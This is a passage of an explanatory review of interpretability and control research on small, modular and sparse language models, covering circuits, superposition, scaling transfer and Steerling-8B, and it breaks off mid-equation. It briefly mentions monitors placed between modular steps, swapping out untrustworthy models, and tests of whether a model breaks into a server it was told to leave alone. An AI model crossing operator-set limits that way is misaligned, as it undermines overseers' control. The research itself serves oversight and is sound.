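# Small and modular language models: whether they are easier to control and debug than frontier systems, and whether control carries over to larger models

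## What control and debugging mean, and how size, modularity and access differ

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A model's size is its number of parameters. Small models have between tens of millions and a few billion. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building such models into a mobile app, sets the upper limit at about 3 billion, while other authors count 7 billion as small. Frontier systems, at the other end of the scale, are the most capable general models available at a given date, together with the tools and safeguards their developers deploy with them.

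A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code, so engineers can't correct it by editing a line. Controllability is how reliably an operator can make an intended change to a model's behaviour without causing unintended ones. Debuggability is how reliably someone can find the cause of a fault, repair it, and confirm that nothing else broke. Some researchers expect both to be easier in small models, or in systems built from separable parts. Others expect the advantage to disappear, or even reverse, at useful levels of capability. Much safety research depends on the answer, because most experimenters can only afford small models and have to hope that their findings carry over to large ones.

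### Separable parts against end-to-end training

Modularity is the degree to which people can use, change or remove parts of a system without disturbing the rest. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue for a highly modular system, "expert orchestration", which replaces the single general model with a large pool of existing ones. "Judge" models score the others on qualities such as factual accuracy or legality, and a "router" uses these scores to choose a model for each query.

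They argue that specialists are easier to repair than general models. When developers patch a general model by retraining, prompting or steering it, they get "whack-a-mole" side effects because the same parameters serve many domains. A specialist has a narrower range of inputs, so there are fewer cases to test. Right answers are also easier to establish, a human expert in the field can help, and improving one specialist leaves the others unchanged. When a task splits into steps, an operator can put a monitor between them and replace a model that proves untrustworthy. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) argues much the same about systems that process images and sound. If each function has its own module, engineers can inspect and debug the modules separately, and a failure in one does not destabilise the whole system. Safety engineers have long made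 a similar argument that faults in a tightly coupled plant spread before anyone can step in, while looser coupling gives people more time and more places to stop them.

This is mostly argument so far. The experiments that Quirke and colleagues cite for orchestration concern price and quality. One system, FrugalGPT, tries models one at a time, accepts the first answer that scores above a threshold, and cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. That is useful, but it does not measure how often a repaired specialist leaves the rest of the system undisturbed. The judges are also new parts that can fail, and the paper itself notes that a router is only about as good as its judge. It concedes too that many specialists will derive from the same foundation models, in which case a fault in the shared base would turn up in all of them. (Six of the ten authors list an affiliation with Martian,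 a company that works on model routing.)

Luthra grants that large models trained end to end, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, perform remarkably well without any explicit division into modules. A plausible reason is that training all the parts together uses errors at the output to adjust every earlier stage, and lets the stages pass along information that a fixed interface between modules would drop. Training this way also blurs the boundaries between the parts, which makes them harder to separate.

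Small models also have trouble with simple instructions. The app in *Less Is More* needed short hints for a word game in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Given the same prompt as a large cloud model, a small model might wrap the JSON in stray markup, translate the field names, stop partway, or return valid JSON with the wrong values. An operator who cannot get a well-formed answer has little control over the model, even if its internals are easy to read. Quirke and colleagues argue, however, that specialists still beat generalists in high-stakes and knowledge-intensive work. Their claim was about 2025 models and needs to be rechecked with each new generation.

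### Size, modularity and access

In this debate, the small models are typically ones anybody can download, while the large ones typically run on a company's servers. If a small model proves easier to debug, the reason may be this difference in access and not its size. Someone who has the weights can keep the version fixed, rerun the same input a month later, record every internal value and delete a component to see what changes. A customer of a hosted model can only send and receive text, and the provider may replace the model between tests.

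*Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) uses small models to untangle software changes, and argues that their practical advantage lies in local deployment and the control over source code that comes with it, "rather than in model size itself".

Access also comes in degrees. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a set of models with the training data, the order in which each model saw the data, and 154 snapshots from each training run. Investigators can use these to study when a behaviour arose and to retrain from an earlier snapshot. The Pythia team did this for gender bias, in an experiment that weights alone would not have allowed. They retrained models so that most pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training were feminine, and bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted.

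Modularity also varies independently of size. A tiny model may have no separable parts, while a very large one may be a mixture of experts, in which a router activates a few of many sub-networks for each piece of text. However, designers usually tune the routing to spread the load rather than to give each expert a meaningful job. Some of what users experience as control comes from software outside the model. *It's Not the Size* (2026) argues that the harness, the software that prompts a small model and has it correct its own output, determines how stable the model is in operation. A fair test of size therefore compares small and large models with the same design, access and surrounding software.

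### Inside a language model

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, so the numbers for "it" can include information from "the dog" six words earlier. MLP blocks process each position separately, and their individual units are called neurons. An activation is any number the model computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same.

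Each attention head and MLP block reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. Any component can therefore affect any later one, which is a large part of why faults are hard to localise. Pythia models range from 6 layers, a width of 512 and 8 heads per layer in the smallest to 36 layers, a width of 5,120 and 40 heads per layer in the largest.

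At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Lower loss is better, and a model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39.

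### Measuring control and debugging

"Easier to control" can refer to several different achievements, and a model may do well on one of them and badly on another.

| Attribute | What a test asks | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | How often does the output meet every stated requirement? | Queries |
| Staying within set limits | How often does the model cross a line the operator drew, when the task rewards crossing it? | Queries, and tools for the model to misuse |
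| Steering from inside | If someone adds a chosen direction to the activations (activation steering), does the target behaviour change, and what else changes? | Weights |
| Tracing a cause | Does altering the supposed cause alter the output? | Weights |
| Removing a capability | Does it stay gone under retraining, and do neighbouring abilities survive? | Weights |
| Using a part alone | How much of the full model's performance on a task does the part keep? | Weights, and a design with usable parts |

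A hosted frontier system may be excellent at following instructions while giving outsiders no means at all of steering it from inside.

Debugging a model means locating a fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Suppose a clinic summarises letters with a small model, which sometimes turns "no history of diabetes" into "history of diabetes". To locate the fault, an investigator writes pairs of letters that differ only in the word "no", runs the model on both, and copies activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, until the summary changes. If this points to two attention heads, she retrains them on letters with many negations. She then checks the model on new letters that phrase negation differently ("denies chest pain"), and on details unrelated to negation, such as dates and dosages. If the model now writes "no" before every illness, the repair has removed the original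 error but left the clinic worse off.

Much of this work relies on ablation, which means setting the activation of one part of the model to zero or to its average to see what depends on that part. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. If each task had its own circuit, repairing a circuit would affect only its task.

Li and Subramani tested that hope on five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, among them addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task they picked out the most influential tenth of the components, and they took as the task's circuit whatever recurred in at least half the examples. Then they switched that circuit off and compared two losses:

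specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit goes − average accuracy lost on that task when another task's circuit goes

For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, knocking out the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage as knocking out the right one. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of scoring influence and 5.4 with another. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the neurons varied more between examples. Those that recurred across examples typically made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in any single example, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. An investigator therefore has to choose between stable components that other tasks also use and more specific ones that change from one input to the next. Addition was a partial exception, since knocking out the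 components exclusive to it cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

So if the clinic retrains two whole heads, it could well disturb the dosages. Li and Subramani point out that the result applies less directly to methods that adjust a direction within the activations. Although these models are small, their parts were not separable.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. A circuit can give the right answers without being a faithful explanation, and researchers can only measure faithfulness indirectly. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit and compare what remains with the full model, with a score of 1 meaning that the two match. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in this procedure, including whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and what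 value to put in place of the missing activation. Published studies make different choices, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Superposition

Circuits overlap partly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has dimensions.

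In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used networks small enough to draw on paper to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, because one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference. The advantage is greater in high dimensions, because a space of *n* dimensions has room for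 only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

A small model has fewer parts to inspect than a large one, but superposition may crowd those parts more. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), when a model packs many more features than its width *m*, the largest overlap between two feature directions cannot fall below roughly √(1/*m*). That minimum is about 0.044 for Pythia's smallest width, 512, and about 0.014 for its largest, 5,120. Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they analysed. They studied loss rather than human readability, and a small model may well track fewer features, so the formula does not settle which size is easier to read. Still, a small model of ordinary design is not transparent by default.

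In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to build transparency into a model instead of explaining it afterwards. They require the readable components to play a causal role in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. They are hopeful about performance, but warn that evaluators mostly rely on proxies such as sparsity, which do not guarantee that a person can understand the result, and that most of these designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

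### Testing whether a result carries over

Transfer across scale means that a property measured on small models holds, or changes as predicted, on larger ones. Testing this requires a size series, which is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so that differences between them are due to size. Pythia is the standard example, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Biderman and colleagues kept design choices that they expected to hurt the smallest models, so that the recipe would be consistent across sizes.

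The investigator measures the property at each size and fits a scaling law, a formula that gives the measured quantity as a function of model size, training data or compute. This is usually a power law such as *L* = *a*/*N*^*b*, where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. The investigator then uses the formula to predict the result for a model larger than any in the fit. Testing that prediction requires measuring the larger model, the step people most often leave out. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), for example, stops at Pythia's 12 billion parameters because models of 30 to 70 billion would have made the design prohibitively expensive and frontier models are out of reach for controlled academic work.

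This method works well for pretraining loss, but performance on particular tasks is much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found trends that reverse or jump and tasks with no trend, and it warns that a regular pattern in one experimental setup may not appear in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

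One partial remedy is to compare models by pretraining loss instead of parameter count. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports findings that suggest this, since loss tracks capability well when the training data is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers another remedy, replacing the fixed formula with a network trained to extrapolate from past results. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Neither remedy was designed for controllability. How well steering works, or how cleanly a capability can be removed, is more like a task score than a loss, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of how either will change with scale.

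Small models lack some properties of larger ones. In the Pythia models, a link between how often a term appears in the training data and how accurately the model handles it emerged only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, after about 45% of training. The link was largely absent in smaller models, so studying those alone would have given little basis for predicting it.

Comparisons between models of different sizes can go badly wrong when the models don't belong to the same size series. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that handle sentences with a misleading beginning. For one type of sentence, the circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness score of 3.48, meaning that it favoured one reading more than three times as strongly as the full model did. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.23. The target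 is 1, so the higher score is not a good one. The difference between the scores can't be attributed to size alone, because the two models come from different families with different training data. The measurement also differed, since the investigators automatically included three early layers in the Gemma circuit but only one, plus the initial token representations, in the Pythia circuit.

Unequal competence causes a similar problem. If a model cannot do a task, there may be no mechanism to find, and ablation can barely lower its accuracy. Li and Subramani found ablation results hard to interpret when they followed a 1-billion-parameter model through its training, because its accuracy stayed around chance for most of the run. Tests of whether a model respects limits have the same problem, since a small model that never breaks into a server it was told to leave alone may simply not know how.

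## Weight-sparse transformers: small circuits that can be read in full

Ordinary small models are hard to analyze because different tasks share components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this sharing by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow one at a time. (This OpenAI team is separate from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who surveyed interpretable designs.)

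### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and were trained on Python code. Most have 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a limit of 256 tokens per input. In normal training, an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly after each batch of text. After each adjustment, Gao and colleagues also kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two entries, a matrix containing 0.90, −0.04, 0.02 and −0.70 would become 0.90, 0, 0 and −0.70. The optimiser still computes adjustments for zeroed weights, so a weight can return if its next adjustment is large enough to place it among the entries kept.

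Training begins with all the weights in use. The share allowed to be nonzero then falls over roughly the first half of the run, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. This milder constraint helped, but tightening it much further worsened the trade-off between ability and readability.

Weight sparsity is meant to discourage superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over fifty channels of the residual stream, the list of numbers it keeps updating for each token. Each channel is one entry in that list, so the model needs at least fifty weights to write the feature and fifty more to read it. Using a single channel takes fewer weights, which matters when few can be nonzero. A mixture of experts is sparse in a different sense, since nearly all the weights inside its experts are nonzero.

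### Pruning a model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, the choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

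They divided the model very finely. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a mask parameter, and the node stays active while that parameter is positive. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. With the model's own weights frozen, the pruning algorithm adjusts the mask parameters to minimise

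task loss + *c* × number of nodes kept

where the constant *c* sets the price of a node. A switch that is either on or off has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow, so the algorithm borrows the slope of a smooth curve. A final search picks the number of nodes that exactly meets a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's across the tasks. The team also ran the reverse test, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

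Counting edges favours sparse models to some degree, since they have fewer weights between any two groups of nodes. In a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories, Drori (2026), *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models beat the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Sparse models therefore have an advantage on some tasks, but the 16-fold figure does not apply generally.

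### Closing a quotation mark

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues drew in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It completes code where the closing quote must match the opening one, so `print("hello` must end in `")` and `print('hello` in `')`.

An attention head weights each earlier position by how well a *query*, computed at the current position, matches a *key*, computed at the earlier one. It then copies a third quantity, the *value*, from each earlier position in proportion to those weights.

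Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects the mark and is positive for either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type. In layer 10, one attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head gives most of its weight to the opening mark and copies the type from there. A positive result raises the probability of `")`, and a negative result raises the probability of `')`.

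With made-up numbers, suppose the match is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The head exponentiates each match and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the opening mark a weight of 54.6 / 63.6, or about 0.86. If a double mark has type +1, the head carries roughly +0.86 to the end of the string.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that this circuit uses. The team hopes this is few enough that someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Some of the circuit's nodes also keep their meaning on ordinary code. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team picked that node as a good example, however, and reports that others are less tidy. The circuit itself is also close to a best case, because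 the team chose the three circuits it interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity and spent about a working day on each.

### Debugging a bracket counter

In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the team names tools that make future systems easier to debug as one of its aims. The bracket-counting circuit comes closest to a demonstration. The task is to close a Python list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it sits inside another list. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the circuit does this in three steps:

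1. A detector channel becomes active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages the detector over everything in the context. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so every position gets the same weight. The average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this depth with a threshold, and raises the probability of `]]` when the depth is above it.

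A reader who notices the average in the second step can guess what will go wrong. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
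| Flat list after a comment with 3 stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

The numbers are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them. When they put unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list long, the complete, unpruned model closed it with one bracket, and the error varied with the size of the depth signal. The long-list failure predicted from the sparse model's circuit also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which presumably rely on a similar average.

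The team diagnoses the fault but does not report a repair. The toy numbers suggest that a small change would not be enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would fix the long nested list, but the short flat list, at 0.10, would then end in two brackets. A repair would have to replace the average with something more like a count. An engineer who had seen only the wrong outputs might well have tried changing the threshold, or added long lists to the training data without knowing whether that would help.

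This circuit was also harder to read than the three steps suggest. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The team left out a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges, and rescaled two activations to make up for parts it considered redundant. The team doubts that anyone could have traced the circuit without data from the task. The remaining hand-read circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. The team claims only a partial explanation of this circuit. Even though a beginner in Python would find all of these tasks trivial, the explanations get less complete from one to the next.

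### Whether the circuits are faithful

Drori suspected that pruning could find circuits that the full model never uses, because similar masks had made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

His most striking test used a nonsense task. The sensible version asks a model to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and to use "she" after a female name. For the nonsense version, he changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason for a model trained on stories to contain a mechanism for that, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task needed about 10 nodes, so real tasks do need smaller circuits, but finding a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model works that way.

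Drori also compared the same nodes before and after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. One attention head focused on the name in the full model. In the pruned circuit, it spread its attention evenly over every word and still gave the right answer, because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except at names.

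Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule also works when both names have the same gender, and the full model did well on those sentences, at 81%. Drori pruned the model 100 times on sentences with names of different genders, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that followed the wrong rule and failed almost completely on names of the same gender.

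Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block reads it, is part of the cause. Pruning shrinks the stream, so normalisation magnifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. His larger model's circuits then generalised better, but his smaller model's generalised worse.

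He thinks the results show a fault in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. He had also set ablated nodes to zero, instead of to their average as in the original method, because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would then have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

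One commenter on Drori's post found the changes of role convincing but was surprised by the result for setting ablated nodes to zero, having generally seen smaller circuits when they were set to their averages. Another had met the same problem in related work and suggested that it arises because a search of a large network can nearly always find nodes whose removal cancels out in just the way the task requires. This commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it survives the worst selection. A third objected that finding a usable screw in a big enough heap of scrap does not show that screws have no purpose, and compared the result to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. A reply pointed out that those subnetworks still need training, while the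 masked random networks had none, and the commenter conceded.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this criticism. They say that their circuits do not fully meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when irrelevant activations are set to any value they take in practice, not only to their average. The criticism applies less to their bracket counter than to their 16-fold figure, because the evidence for the bracket counter includes how the unpruned model behaves on inputs unlike those used for pruning. Drori's bad pronoun circuits fail this kind of test. The 16-fold figure depends on pruning throughout and would be worth remeasuring with an algorithm that resists these shortcuts.

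### Testing single weights without pruning

Drori's criticism leaves open whether sparse training makes the weights themselves more readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test this without pruning or choosing a task. They switch off a single weight, run the model on a body of text, and record where its predictions change most. They then give those passages to a commercial language model, which writes short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters. For one weight, the function checks whether the current word is `import` or `from`.

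To score a function, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the function returns true:

recovery = 1 − (*L*_f − *L*_0) / (*L*_off − *L*_0)

Here *L*_0 is the model's normal loss, *L*_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and *L*_f is the loss with the weight on only where the function returns true. If these are 2.3000, 2.3040 and 2.3005, recovery is 0.875, so the function accounts for most of what the weight contributes. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the opposite function's recovery is at most 0.25, and the function returns true for at most half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten fresh samples of text.

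By that version, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, 1.5% for Drori's dense model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because both learned from the same stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim got rates that differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the four models being described always ranked in the same order.

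This is decent evidence that sparse training has an effect by itself, but the result is modest, since about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a description covers when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of their functions depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, and none tracks a condition such as being inside an open string. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that this kind of function cannot express.

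### Size and cost

Gao and colleagues trained models of many sizes and degrees of sparsity, and measured ability by pretraining loss and readability by circuit size. With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but worse loss. Increasing the total while keeping the number of *nonzero* weights fixed improved both. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

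The second finding is the encouraging one for whether control carries over to larger models, because readability improved with size, though only over a limited range. The team writes that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge". For comparison, the smallest Pythia model has 70 million weights, nearly all of them in use. Training on more text didn't help readability either, because it generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the pretraining loss.

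Gao and colleagues also estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Some of the extra computation looks avoidable, such as the work wasted on the many neurons that go dead during training, but the team argues that no chip could close the gap completely. They conclude that nobody will train an interpretable frontier model this way. Their more realistic goal is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in the hope that patterns found there also turn up in larger systems.

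Restricting activations may be cheaper than restricting weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and gave each MLP block in a five-layer model 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 may be active for any token. They then had GPT-4o-mini describe individual neurons and use its own descriptions to predict when each would be active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model of equal loss and 50% for guessing. Across 35 small models, the loss fitted

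*L* = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the number of neurons in a block as a multiple of the model's width, and *K* is the number that may be active. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore costs nothing in loss if the blocks become about 2.3 times as wide.

Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for 15 individual predictions, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one. Those circuits are not comparable with OpenAI's, because each accounts for a single sentence, not a whole task. The procedure sets every neuron outside the circuit to zero, so Drori's doubts apply here too. The formula comes from tiny models trained on children's stories, so it is weak evidence of what wider blocks would do for a model that writes software.

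### Sparse circuits from dense models

Dense models need much less compute, so the obvious alternative is to make an existing one sparse, most simply by deleting its least important weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers, which classify images, and then retrained the models to recover accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated clusters, but the models' decisions were no simpler. The circuit for an average image class contained 15.0% of the original model's nodes and 15.6% to 15.9% of the pruned models' nodes. The circuits had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% pruning and 9 times fewer at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models.

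Zhang guarded against two of the weaknesses that Drori had found. Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and prevented normalisation from magnifying what was left after ablation. Without the second safeguard, the pruned models' circuits would have looked misleadingly small. Zhang's negative result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because none of the models Zhang tested were sparse from the start of training. Zhang hypothesises that training with few connections can organise a computation around that limit, whereas later pruning only removes connections from a computation that formed without it.

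Gao and colleagues tried to keep the dense model as it is and train a sparse one to mirror it. At each layer they add small "bridges" that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also includes hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions. If this works, an operator can read the sparse model in place of the dense one, make a change there and carry it over to the dense model.

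The team tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse partner, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change over the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the tests involved only two channels, both picked by hand. For frontier models, they suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusals, which would save computation but leave the rest of the model unexplained.

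In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each dense weight matrix *W* by a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros, without using a second model. Each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and an investigator can ablate it like a neuron. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and retrained the remaining nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained to be sparse from the start, and their method used less than 1% as much text.

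The circuits from the two approaches were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit in the sparse-trained model hardly hurt performance or even improved it, which suggests that the model did not rely on the circuit. This is not fair evidence against OpenAI's models, because the sparse-trained model of Yan and colleagues kept about 32% of its weights and had no limit on its activations, so it was far less sparse than a model that keeps one weight in a thousand.

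Researchers have also factorised the weights of much larger models than those they have trained to be sparse. On Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues' method needed fewer edges to account for a task than rival methods that learn a replacement for part of the model. But they replaced only one matrix and left the rest dense.

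## Steerling-8B: named concepts built into the model and measured across sizes

Weight-sparse training aims to make a model's whole computation readable, but so far it works only in small models. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is larger, with 8 billion parameters, but is designed to make only part of its computation readable. Its transformer is dense and no easier to read than any other, but just before the output, a "concept module" splits the model's internal state into contributions from concepts, about a quarter of which have names. Users can see which concepts raised a word's score and turn them up or down.

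Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that this layer becomes easier to interpret as the model grows, and that results from small models can be used to predict by how much. If they are right, at least one kind of transparency carries over to larger models. All the figures come from the developer, which also serves the model to customers, so it matters how the team obtained them.

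### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for a concept that people named in advance. A bird classifier, for example, might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those estimates alone. The usual drawback, described in Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable designs, is that a strict bottleneck discards whatever the list of concepts leaves out, so it often loses accuracy. Hybrid designs add a side channel for the missing information. They are more accurate but harder to trust, because the model can use the side channel for information that the named concepts should have carried.

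A named concept can also encode information beyond what its label describes, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, the number for "sports" might also encode gender. Changing that number would still have the effect the arithmetic predicts, but the label would be incomplete.

Steerling is a hybrid with two side channels. One holds unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and the other holds whatever is left.

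### Labelling the training text

To train such a model, Madsen and colleagues needed text labelled with concepts. They used Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter language model, to attach short tags to 44 million passages, which produced 14 million distinct tags. They grouped these into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, used Mistral-Small to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, including a little over a hundred for tone, demographic references and safety-related content. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

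The labels are usable but noisy. A language model rated them on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the original tags.

The team also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most over-represented in passages with that label, and nine people tried to name the concept from the words alone. The participants judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 and other participants' names averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them.

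This is decent evidence that the names fit the labelled text, although it covers only 34 of the 33,732 concepts. The participants saw nothing the model had computed, so the result is not evidence about Steerling's internal workings.

### An output score as an exact sum

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, in any order, where an ordinary model writes from left to right. For each position, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state *h*. The concept module divides this into three parts:

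*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

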